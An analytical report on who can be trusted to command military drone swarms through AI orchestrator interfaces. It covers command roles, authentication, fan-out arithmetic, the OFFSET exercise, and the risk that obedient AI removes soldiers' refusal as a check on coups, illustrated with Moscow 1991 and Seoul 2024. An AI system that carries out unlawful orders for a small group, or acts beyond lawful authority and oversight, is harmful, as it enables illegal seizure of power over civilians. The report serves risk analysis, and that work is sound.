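# Who should be trusted to command large military forces through AI-assisted interfaces

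## What these command interfaces are and where the trust problem arises

A command interface is the equipment and software through which a person gives orders to a force and sees what it does. Examples include a field radio used with a map, and a remote pilot's console. Armed forces and their suppliers are now building interfaces that let a person speak, type or draw an instruction, which software called an orchestrator turns into separate tasks for many uncrewed vehicles. Those vehicles may form a swarm, in which they coordinate with one another and take orders as a group.

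In January 2026 the United States opened a prize challenge for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into machine actions, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). In November the Department of War announced progress but had not yet published results, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Military swarming remains largely unproven in combat, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge*, and the drone light shows most people have seen follow preprogrammed routes. Claims about what one person can command therefore rest mostly on prototypes and demonstrations.

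Every armed force already has to decide whom to trust with weapons. Orchestrators change that problem because they take over work that people used to do to carry out a commander's orders. The people who did that work could also notice when something was wrong with an order.

### One order, two paths

The order "search this district and stop any vehicle leaving it" leaves a good deal open. "Stop" could mean wave down, block or fire on. The order also doesn't specify whether ambulances are exempt, when it lapses, or what to do if three hundred families try to leave at once.

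In a conventional force, the commander's staff starts closing these gaps. The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), divides the standard written order into five parts: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Staff officers must fill in each part, so they have to decide where the district ends and which units take which roads. They deliberately leave some decisions open. The Army prefers mission orders, which state the result and leave the method to the subordinate commander, because it holds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle.

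The subordinate commander then repeats the order back. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page of Marine Corps University training material, a commanding officer explains that this "confirmation brief" lets him and his staff find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between his plan and his subordinates' plans. In *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, Crissman (2022), a retired US general, pairs it with a "backbrief", which helps clarify what each member of the team will contribute. After that, company commanders choose the roadblocks, and a crew at one of them meets the ambulance and has to respond.

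People can raise questions at each of these points. The U.S. Army tells commanders to welcome ideas that contradict people of higher rank, and it expects subordinates to use their own initiative when existing orders no longer make sense. But the Army's manual describes what it wants from its units, which may differ from what they do. The Army's stated purpose in encouraging this behavior is also to serve the commander's intent better, not to police the commander. A crew that waves the ambulance through is presumably doing what the commander would have wanted. The manual is weaker evidence that the same crew would refuse an order the commander fully meant.

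With an orchestrator, the operator says the same nine words into a headset. A speech model turns the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into an area, an action and a set of conditions that a planning program can use. The program then splits up the job. Some vehicles would search streets while others watched the exits, and the software would move them as reports came in. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes similar research on underwater vehicles, in which one operator gives guidance at the level of intent and a supervisory agent generates the tasks, assigns roles and coordinates the team.

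NextGen Defense describes company footage of a demonstration in which Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator confirmed a human's orders and sent ground vehicles to hidden positions. Drones launched from the vehicles and found the target, then one struck it while another kept watch and produced a report of the mission. Because the vendor made the footage, it is better evidence of what the company means to sell than of how the system behaves when something goes wrong. In a similar, small-scale US military experiment in January 2026, one "brain" drone led three expendable ones against three simulated tanks. The software firm involved told Breaking Defense (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*) that a single operator picked the targets and left the details to the AI.

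Engineers call this kind of work human supervisory control. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define it as a process in which a person occasionally gives commands to, and receives feedback from, a computer connected to the task. The operator's attention moves from steering to planning.

The software still has to handle the ambulance. Either somebody decided how months earlier, while writing the software's rules or training its models, or nobody did and the software treats the ambulance like any other van. A designer can recover part of the confirmation brief by having the software display its plan and wait for approval. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said in the Defense Innovation Unit notice that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and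 why. But a displayed plan that shows the software interpreted the order correctly doesn't test whether the operator should have given it. A subordinate commander who repeats an order back can check both, because the commander also has an opinion of the order.

Operators may also lose contact with the vehicles after they set off. Breaking Defense quotes guidance to companies that requires the orchestrator to work when communications are intermittent and to show operators how much contact they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator may believe that a spoken order will call off the search even though the vehicles can no longer receive it.

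### Five roles

Discussions of "human control" over such systems often speak of a single human. The district order involves at least five roles, which different people may hold:

- The authority permits force in the first place and sets its limits. This might be a government that has allowed troops to search vehicles but not to fire on those that flee.
- The commander decides that this district needs searching tonight.
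- The operator enters the order at the command interface. The operator may be the commander, or a corporal sitting beside the commander.
- The administrator keeps the system running, which includes creating accounts, installing updates and loading the maps. An administrator who redraws the district's boundary changes what the order does without giving any order.
- The supplier builds the software and often goes on repairing it after delivery.

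Official and press descriptions do not clearly distinguish the commander from the operator. The Defense Innovation Unit refers to a battlefield commander's intent, while Breaking Defense's account of the same programme describes a single ordinary servicemember without special training. The two differ in rank and experience, so a safeguard that suits one may not suit the other.

These interfaces usually come from more than one company. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes one successful submission to the Pentagon's challenge, based on a document that Bloomberg reviewed. Applied Intuition is responsible for the swarm interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation for integration and Noda AI for the orchestration software, with an OpenAI model between the human operator and the machines. People familiar with the matter said the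 model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting, and an OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory. That may be a fair account of the contract, but translation also involves interpretation, because turning "stop any vehicle" into instructions requires choosing what "stop" means.

The distinction between roles matters most when something goes wrong. Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and answers for what subordinates do with that authority. This rule works when a commander hands the headset to a corporal, but it fits the supplier badly because the company's engineers are not the commander's subordinates, and the commander has probably never met them.

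### Who is speaking, and what they may order

Authentication means checking that a person or message is what it claims to be. Authorisation is the set of orders that an authenticated person is allowed to give. Suppose a captain logs in with a valid card and fingerprint and orders the swarm to stop vehicles in the neighbouring district, which belongs to another unit. Authentication has worked, but the system will block the order only if someone wrote the captain's authorisation narrowly enough to exclude it.

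An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it. The term implies no guilt, since the captain, the corporal, the administrator and some of the supplier's engineers are all insiders from their first day. A compromised operator is an authorised operator whose access someone else is using, or whose orders, because of malice, coercion, impairment or deception, no longer serve the lawful command. The definition is wide because a captain who has joined a coup, one whose family is being held hostage, one who has not slept for three days and one who is acting on a forged message from headquarters may all type the same order. Stronger authentication helps much only when a stranger is using the captain's account.

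The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before a critical act can happen. It addresses the cases that authentication misses, provided the second person has enough time and information to judge independently and has not been deceived by the same forged message.

### The always/never requirement

Any safeguard on a weapon can also stop its proper use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in his work on nuclear control. As War on the Rocks summarises it, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear weapons, judges that political leaders asked the impossible of military organisations on the "always" side. They wanted commands that could strike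 an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year and under every conceivable circumstance.

Getting proper orders through conflicts with blocking improper ones, because the first goal favors letting officers act alone and the second favors requiring them to act together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two officers is out of reach 5% of the time and has a 1% chance of being willing to give an improper order. If either may act alone, a proper order fails only when both are out of reach, which happens 0.25% of the time, but the chance of misuse is about 2%. If both must act together, the chance of misuse falls to 0.01%, but a proper order fails almost 10% of the time. No arrangement of these two officers improves both numbers. These calculations assume that the officers fail independently, but a single jammed link could cut off both.

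States have faced the same choice in designing whole chains of command. To ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed, a state can let lower commanders use them if they lose contact with the capital. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that states endanger strategic stability when they delegate nuclear use in this way early in a crisis.

For a swarm, the "always" requirement means that the force still obeys when the enemy is jamming its radios and the usual operator is dead. Designers can support this with spare operators, consoles that any soldier can use, and vehicles that carry on alone, but each of these also helps a thief or a mutineer. Logins, approvals and orders that expire support the "never" requirement, but each may lock out a lawful operator in the middle of an attack. A remote stop signal carries a worse risk, because an enemy who learns to send it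 can switch the force off. A few measures support both requirements, such as a sturdier radio link, which helps both lawful orders and recalls arrive.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Nuclear launch is the best documented case of a very large force commanded by very few people. The United States has had to decide who may give the order, how crews verify it and, through its Personnel Reliability Program, who may handle the weapons. Officials have discussed only some of this in public. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, warned at a Senate hearing in November 2017 that secrecy limited what he could say (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

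Informed people at the hearing also described the same system differently. Senator Bob Corker, the chairman, said that only the president can order nuclear use and that nobody can revoke the order once given and verified. Senator Benjamin Cardin said there were no checks on that authority, and attributed this partly to the roughly half hour a missile takes to arrive from Russia. Kehler answered that people control the system throughout, that a decision involves assessment, review and consultation, and that the military does not blindly follow orders, which must be legal. Both accounts can be true, because many people take part in the decision but the president needs nobody's agreement. An orchestrator could put a junior operator in a similar position, without the people who assess, review and consult on a president's decision.

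Differences in the orders themselves weaken the comparison. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Planners prepare the options in advance, when lawyers and commanders have time to examine them, and in a crisis the president chooses among them. An operator with a swarm, who may be quite junior, might give dozens of orders in a night and make up each one on the spot.

These differences affect some safeguards more than others. Checking who sent a message is much the same task in both settings, but checking whether the message is permissible is easier for a nuclear launch. Any launch without a presidential order is improper, and a crew can compare a launch order with a known format and a known set of plans. There is no such list for "search this district and stop any vehicle leaving it", which may be lawful as a whole but unlawful when applied to one particular car. A compromised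 operator could also do great harm through a long series of individually unremarkable orders. Procedures designed for one momentous order will tend to miss that, and a second person who must approve every instruction all night will probably stop reading them.

Many swarm orders allow more time for checking than a nuclear crew under attack would have. Nuclear planners accepted a short decision time because they feared losing their missiles on the ground. A search of a district can usually wait five minutes, though defence against incoming drones cannot.

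### Four questions

Different institutions decide who commands a swarm, what that person may order, who must agree, and who can stop them. It helps to consider these decisions separately rather than ask only whether the person can be trusted.

The answers can partly substitute for one another. If the captain's authorisation covers one district, six hours and no use of weapons, a poor choice of captain does limited damage. If it covers a whole city with live munitions, safety depends almost entirely on who the captain is, or on whoever else must approve. Administrators and suppliers complicate every answer, because a person who can edit the captain's permissions or replace the software may be able to command the force without the captain.

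A power to stop the force is easier to include in a design than to make effective. The Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode in which the computer decides to fire and the operator may veto it. Cummings and colleagues report that operators had about 15 seconds to do so, too little time to identify the false targets that the radar was known to produce or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. In the spring of 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 even though a person held a veto over the launches, and investigators linked the incidents to problems in that mode. The Patriot is a defensive weapon whose computer proposes the targets, so the case is not a close match for an operator who orders a search.

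## How one person can direct a hundred or more machines

One person can direct a hundred or more machines by giving a few orders to groups instead of steering each vehicle. Software turns those orders into routes and tasks, and the person returns to a group only when it needs a decision. How many machines one person can handle this way depends heavily on how long the groups can run without help.

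The most detailed public account of one person directing a hundred or more machines comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and sent them through mock towns that the US military uses for urban training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's system and estimates the strain on the two people who operated it.

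### From order to report

An order passes through six stages between the operator's instruction and the swarm's report. In the OFFSET system they worked like this:

| Stage | What happened | What the operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The operator chose a task from a menu, pointed at a building, or started part of a prepared plan | The order |
| Interpretation | Almost none, because each menu entry had a fixed meaning | The settings for the task |
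| Plan | The team wrote plans in several phases beforehand and tried them in a simulator | The whole plan, drawn as a tree above a model of the town |
| Assignment | A central program chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment | The chosen vehicles, before launch for a prepared plan and afterwards for an instant order |
| Execution | Each vehicle worked out its own route and tried to free itself if something blocked it | The planned route of any vehicle the operator pointed at |
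| Report back | Vehicles sent their position, battery level and findings over a mobile-phone network | Symbols, counts and spoken alerts, for as long as the link lasted |

The operator could inspect a plan before any vehicle moved only if the plan had been prepared in advance. Pointing at a branch of the plan highlighted the vehicles and areas involved. For an instant order, the operator pointed at a building and requested surveillance, and the central program selected vehicles and sent them. The operator saw which ones were going only after the program had selected them. On the last day, two operators shared the swarm, and neither could see an order the other was preparing until the system had issued it.

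The shortcut exists because inspection takes time. Naming particular vehicles gave the operator more control but took longer. A designer who wants one person to handle many machines therefore has a reason to favour orders that leave the operator the least to check.

OFFSET is good evidence about assignment, execution and reporting, but weak evidence about interpretation, which the newer orchestrators make much harder by removing the menus. Lieutenant General Donovan told the Defense Innovation Unit that he wanted people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The software must then fill in whatever the operator leaves unsaid, as with the order to search the district. To check what it filled in, the operator must read a plan, which takes up some of the time saved by speaking.

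### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can direct at an acceptable level of performance. A common estimate uses two times. The neglect time, NT, is how long a machine goes on performing acceptably with nobody attending to it. The interaction time, IT, is how long the operator must spend on it before leaving it alone again. Then:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can control at once. It equals NT/IT + 1, where neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can look after itself and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on each machine in turn. With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can deal with eight other machines before returning to the first, which gives a fan-out of nine. If each command goes to a group of 12 machines that act on it together, the operator can direct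 9 × 12 = 108 machines with the same amount of attention.

Grouping the machines accounts for most of that number. To direct 108 machines separately at 15 seconds each, the operator would need every machine to run unattended for 1,605 seconds, or almost 27 minutes. The drones in OFFSET ran out of battery after 10 to 20 minutes.

Nine groups is also a maximum that leaves the operator no spare time, because nine visits of 15 seconds fill the entire 135-second cycle. An operator working at that rate is always attending to whichever group needs help next, and has no time to check a group that seems to be doing well but has misunderstood its order, or to consider whether the order was a good idea.

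In practice operators fall short of the ceiling because the formula leaves out two delays. A group may have to wait while the operator helps another, and the operator has to find out what a group has been doing before deciding what it should do next. If these delays add 15 seconds to every visit, the divisor becomes 30 and the fan-out drops to five groups of 12, or 60 machines.

The formula also leaves out surprises, which can be worse. Suppose wind scatters one group, and each of its 12 drones now needs its own 15 seconds of attention. That takes three minutes, but the other eight groups can manage alone for only two.

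A ratio such as "one operator, 100 drones" means little without a stated task and standard of performance. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that fan-out, the number of machines one person can control, varies so widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

### The OFFSET exercise of November 2021

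The final OFFSET exercise took place at Fort Campbell from 3 to 19 November 2021. The team brought up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, and could add simulated vehicles that the operator commanded in the same way as real ones. The operator stood in a room out of sight of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and gave orders with two hand controllers.

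A chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. A program used these readings to estimate the operator's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload. Over twelve shifts it produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, or 3.1%, were overload (Adams and colleagues report 3.2%). That is about half an hour of overload in seventeen hours.

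They conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots on real-world missions. In the shift they describe most fully, on 16 November, the operator sent out 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team had added 30 simulated ones. These are totals of different vehicles used over a period, and fewer were moving at any one moment.

The overload came in bursts. Distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the 16 November shift, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The operator loaded a plan containing eight orders and launched it within seconds. Many vehicles then blocked one another near the launch area. An operator would usually wait for the vehicles to clear the jam themselves, but because visitors were watching, this one stepped in early and wrote new orders by hand. About 16% of the workload estimates in that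 period indicated overload, compared with about 5% during the rest of the shift.

The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It happened the following day, in the strongest gusts the team had ever worked in. The mobile-phone network kept failing, so the team had restarted with 30 simulated vehicles. The operator was struggling to get any orders through, which made this small swarm harder work than a large one on a good network.

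Later in that shift the team went back to real vehicles, and some of the older drones began dropping out of the sky almost as soon as they launched. Colleagues were asking for a recall, but the operator's display was not receiving data from the vehicles, and the operator could not issue one until the data came back a few minutes later. No enemy was interfering. This delay is more troubling than the 3% for anyone relying on a person's ability to recall a swarm.

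One operator told the researchers about feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment could not be trusted. The software assigned real and simulated drones to the same order without distinguishing between them, so the operator had to pick simulated drones out of the staging area by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing there. In terms of the formula, the operator had gone from directing a group of 12 back to handling machines one at a time.

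**How far the result generalizes.** Both operators had helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since October 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people ran the assignment program, changed batteries and watched for accidents. A colleague also told the operator which plan or task to issue, so for much of the time the study's two "swarm commanders" were entering someone else's decisions.

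Printed tags stood in for people and threats. A drone read the square code on a tag and looked up in a table whether it marked a non-combatant, an enemy or a bomb. Nobody had to distinguish an ambulance from a van, so the exercise left out the part of the job where a mistake would matter most. The designers also assumed fast, reliable data links, but the links failed often enough without jamming that a real opponent would presumably make the operator's job much harder.

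The 3% figure could be too high or too low. The team could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so it used an average from a model of a different task. One operator ranked vision as the largest part of their workload. On the other hand, stress raised some readings even when the operator was doing little. Workload estimates measure strain, so they would not detect a calm operator sending vehicles to the wrong building.

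### When the swarm changes size

Swarms shrink as vehicles fail and grow when reinforcements arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested how these changes in size affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 flocking drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers reported its colour and rated their own workload from 1 to 7.

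When the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they reported the same workload or a lower one. Hunt and colleagues think the effort of the harder clip lingers, while gradual growth helps people adjust. Larger changes did not have these effects on workload, but they did affect accuracy, which fell when the swarm suddenly grew by eight or more drones and rose when it shrank.

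If the effect holds outside the laboratory, an operator who is losing drones one by one may get less relief than the swarm's smaller size suggests. The fan-out formula cannot show this because it leaves out what happened in the last few minutes. But the differences were modest, and the viewers only watched. The researchers say that software can do most of the monitoring in a real swarm, and that the operator would spend more time giving tasks and dealing with new problems. The experiment is a reason to vary the size of the swarm when testing an interface, though it does not establish what size is safe.

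### The record since OFFSET

The Pentagon wants an orchestrator partly because it is short of people. Commanders cannot spare troops to fly drones one at a time as Ukrainian units do, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. Earlier Navy events offered little alternative. One used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreography.

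The Defense Innovation Unit organised its $100 million challenge as a series of sprints of increasing difficulty. Companies had to apply by 25 January 2026, and any that failed to complete a sprint dropped out. Those that performed well would move straight to follow-on contracts. The government expected to make several awards and will pay out no more than $100 million in total.

People familiar with the contest told the Los Angeles Times that it would last six months, which would have taken it to July, but it was still unfinished in November, when the Department of War issued a statement reported by Newsroom America. Evaluators tested the entries live, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and worked with a range of vehicles. These are sensible criteria, but they would not show whether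 operators noticed when the software had misread an order. The department may have tested that too without announcing it.

Companies have also tested this kind of control with live weapons, but with far fewer machines. At a military range in Florida, one operator directed three armed drones against three separate targets, using onboard hardware and swarm software from the company Auterion. The drones destroyed all three targets, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese news report. The operator designated the targets, and software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, said the goal was to decide to strike faster than the enemy could react. That speed would also leave very little time for anyone on the operator's own side to object.

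One operator used Swarm Aero's software to direct air and sea vehicles at a US Navy experiment in Key West, where the company reported three hits from three live shots (Swarm Aero, 2026). Its chief executive spoke of "dozens" of assets. The company also listed seven "unique platforms" in its results, which may mean seven vehicles or seven types of vehicle.

Both accounts come from the companies, and three shots are too few to establish much. A system that hits only 40% of the time would hit three out of three about one time in sixteen, and companies can choose which attempts to announce.

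The largest number comes from Chinese state television, which has broadcast an unverified claim that one soldier can direct 200 drones. Even if the claim is accurate, it does not show what the soldier was doing. Two hundred drones that follow a single order to fly in formation need about as much attention as one drone. Comparing the claim with OFFSET would require knowing how many separate groups there were, how often the soldier had to intervene, and what happened when the radio link failed.

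The evidence for large numbers and the evidence for lethal use come from different tests. OFFSET used around a hundred machines without live weapons, while the two company tests used live weapons and had three targets each. Concluding from these tests that one person could direct a hundred armed drones would assume that combining large numbers with live weapons creates no new problems. Identifying targets could be one, since OFFSET made that task easy.

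### Headsets, workload sensors and brain-computer interfaces

Some of the equipment meant to extend an operator's reach already works in the field, including the virtual-reality headset, which OFFSET demonstrated under fairly rough conditions. The headset let the operator look at the side of a building or follow a drone indoors, which is hard to do on a flat map. But cold weather had affected the hand controllers at an earlier exercise, so the operators kept them warm inside their clothes. The display software also crashed in the middle of a shift. The headset needed a suitable room with tracking beacons on tripods, which would be hard to provide in the back of a moving vehicle.

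OFFSET also showed that workload sensors could produce a usable record for researchers to study. Adams and colleagues describe earlier laboratory work in which software used workload estimates to adjust its own level of autonomy or the way it interacted with the person. Performance improved, but the participants were supervising a single simulated aircraft. Having a swarm take over more decisions when its operator is overloaded is a proposal based on that result. A drawback is that the software would gain the most freedom when the operator understood least about what it was doing.

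The OFFSET data give little support for using workload sensors to detect an operator who is acting under threat. On the day of the official visit, stress raised one operator's heart rate and breathing, and the sensors recorded this as heavy physical effort, although the operator had not moved enough to explain it. Sensors that mistake stress for exertion are unlikely to show whether an operator is afraid of a kidnapper or nervous in front of important guests.

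The operators usually rated their workload lower than the program did, so their own reports were not a good substitute for its estimates. One operator gave the highest possible rating for stress shortly before the visitors' shift began, then reported fairly low workload while giving a large number of orders. If the program's estimates are roughly right, an operator who is struggling may still tell a supervisor that they are coping.

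A brain-computer interface turns signals from the brain into commands. Using one to direct a swarm is still a proposal. The Orchestrator challenge is for interfaces that use voice, text and touch, and the OFFSET operators used their hands. Even measuring brain activity is difficult in this setting, and Adams and colleagues list EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp, among the methods that are not practical in changing environments.

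A perfect brain-computer interface might also help less than it seems, because it would shorten only the part of the interaction time that the operator spends entering the order. If that part takes 3 of the 15 seconds in the earlier example, removing it raises the fan-out from 9 to 11. The operator still needs the other 12 seconds to see what a group is doing and decide what it should do next. The 3 seconds are also somewhat useful, because an operator can change their mind while giving an order.

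Better grouping and longer neglect times would raise the fan-out far more than any device the operator wears. Both come from letting the software decide more. In the same example, doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the fan-out from 9 to 17, and groups of 12 would then bring one person's force to 204 machines. Each group would also act for four minutes without anyone looking at it.

### Less training and a larger pool of operators

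The OFFSET interface was complex enough to require some training, and the two people in the study had years of practice. Suppliers now aim to require much less training. Swarm Aero says operators can run full missions on its software after "a few hours of exposure".

The Pentagon has accepted short training for simpler weapons. According to SlashGear's *30,000 New Drones*, operators in a 2026 contest for one-way attack drones trained for at most two hours on each system before the tests, which included hitting targets 6.2 miles away. About 100 service members took part. They presumably had military experience, and they were not directing swarms, so the contest is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what a beginner could do with a hundred machines.

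A force has good reasons to want an interface that understands ordinary speech. If the usual operator is killed, somebody else can take over within minutes. But long training also limits who can use a weapon, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Few people can fly a combat aircraft. Their instructors have watched them for months, their units know who they are, and a stranger in the cockpit could do little. A speech interface removes that obstacle. A clerk on the same base, a soldier from another unit, or an enemy who captures the equipment while somebody is still logged in could use it, unless the force has added controls that stop them.

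The Pentagon is also planning for specialists. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Secretary of War ordered officials on 30 September 2026 to prepare a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, and that Army guidance issued the next day calls for larger career fields in unmanned systems and robotics. A career field gives a force a known group of people it has trained and can check, but it does not stop anyone outside that group from using an interface that requires no special skill.

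Better interfaces may also simplify some parts of the job much more than others. Launching the swarm at Fort Campbell took seconds. The difficult work came afterwards, when vehicles blocked one another, the network failed or the software selected the wrong drones. The people who handled these problems had helped to build the system. A few hours of training might be enough to start an operation but not to regain control of it. That is a serious problem for a lawful unit, which has to deal with the consequences. An unauthorised user who only wants to start an attack may not need any more training than that.

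## What is lost when an order needs fewer people to carry it out

A battalion that receives an unlawful order contains several hundred people who might refuse, question or delay it. An operator with an AI orchestrator may need none of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of where this could lead. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI. The paper covers coups, in which a few people illegally take over a state. These include military coups, which come from within the armed forces, and executive coups, in which someone who already leads the government removes the limits on their own power.

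### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going.
2. Those people can refuse. Forethought regards human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history.
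3. AI systems will be able to replace them, soldiers included.
4. The replacements may obey one person or a small group. A ruler has to earn a soldier's allegiance and keep it, but whoever designs a machine decides whom it obeys.
5. A fraction of the armed forces can be enough to take power, provided the rest do not intervene.

If all five hold, a small group could use force that a human army would have withheld.

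The claims about dependence and refusal can be checked against past cases, but the claim about replacement is a forecast. Forethought says its scenarios require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, including systems that outperform top human experts at weapons design and strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The orchestrators now under development do much less. In the search of the district, they could replace the crew at a roadblock if the vehicles only had to watch, block or fire, but the force would still need soldiers to open car boots and question drivers. The argument therefore already applies, but only to orders that vehicles can complete by themselves.

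The premise about obedience also holds today, though for an innocent reason. According to Forethought, designers build current military AI only to follow instructions, and armed forces rely on human operators to keep within the law. This arrangement is sensible while there are many operators, but it becomes riskier as their number falls.

In many countries the head of state formally commands the armed forces, and so would have a respectable reason to ask for obedient machines. Forethought imagines a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tensions rise with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In this scenario, the government could sign the contract without anyone planning a coup.

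Forethought supports the claim that a fraction of the military is enough for a coup by citing the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and the 150 who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon. Gabon is a poor example, because French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. All three were young states with weak institutions, and Forethought accepts that coups are rare in mature democracies.

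Two failed takeovers show more clearly how refusal works in a large, professional force. Neither involved AI-directed weapons, so they can show which people held an operation back, but not what a swarm would have done in those people's place.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials announced that it had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom it was holding at his holiday residence in Crimea. Its members included Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded almost all the armed force in the country. Tanks entered Moscow that morning. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, went to the republic's parliament building and called for resistance, and thousands of people gathered around it.

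The committee's generals planned to storm the building on the second night with the KGB's Alpha unit, paratroopers and interior ministry troops, but the attack never came. Alpha's officers later said they had told their commander, Viktor Karpukhin, that they would not take part. General Boris Gromov, the deputy interior minister, kept his ministry's troops away. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, stayed in contact with Yeltsin's side while appearing to prepare for the assault. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force, urged Yazov to withdraw. A few tank crews under Major Sergei Evdokimov had joined the defenders on the first day. On 21 August, after three civilians died in a clash with armoured vehicles, Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow and the coup collapsed.

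The coup probably failed because people refused or delayed, since the committee had no other quick way to remove Yeltsin. The hesitation that mattered most came from generals and the officers of one elite unit. But the evidence about their motives is poor. They told their stories after the coup had failed, when it was to their advantage to have refused, and they disagree about whether anyone gave a final order to attack. No court settled the matter. Russia's parliament granted the plotters an amnesty in February 1994, which ended the trial for all except General Valentin Varennikov, who rejected the amnesty and was acquitted.

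An armed swarm could have done part of Alpha's job without Alpha's officers. But the committee also lacked nerve, and a swarm could not have changed that, since Yazov himself called the troops back.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Soldiers and police surrounded the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote. Lawmakers broke through the blockade and voted to repeal the decree, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

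In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges considered the use of troops against the Assembly the core of the case, as The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports. Their findings are not yet final, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

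Senior officials willingly helped Yoon. The judges said the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had encouraged him. They convicted the national police commissioner, the Seoul police commissioner and the Assembly's security chief, among others, of playing key roles.

No objection in the cabinet stopped Yoon from issuing the decree. The law required a cabinet meeting, but several of the ministers he called in have testified that he only told them what he had decided. Han Duck-soo, then the prime minister, says he tried to dissuade him. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned Han's conviction for aiding the decree, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help (WFTV, *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*).

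Officers lower in the chain of command slowed the operation. Kim Hyeong-gi, who commanded a special forces battalion, testified that his subordinates had opposed the order to remove lawmakers and helped protect the country's democracy, according to KBS World's *Mantan Presiden Yoon Sangkal Tuduhan Pemberontakan di Sidang Pengadilan ke-2*. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told the Constitutional Court that his commander had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building. Cho said he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to it. Another colonel in the same command held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody had told him why they needed to enter restricted airspace. He may not have known he was resisting anything, since asking the purpose of a flight was part of his job.

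The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court rejected Yoon's argument that martial law was too brief to do any harm. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

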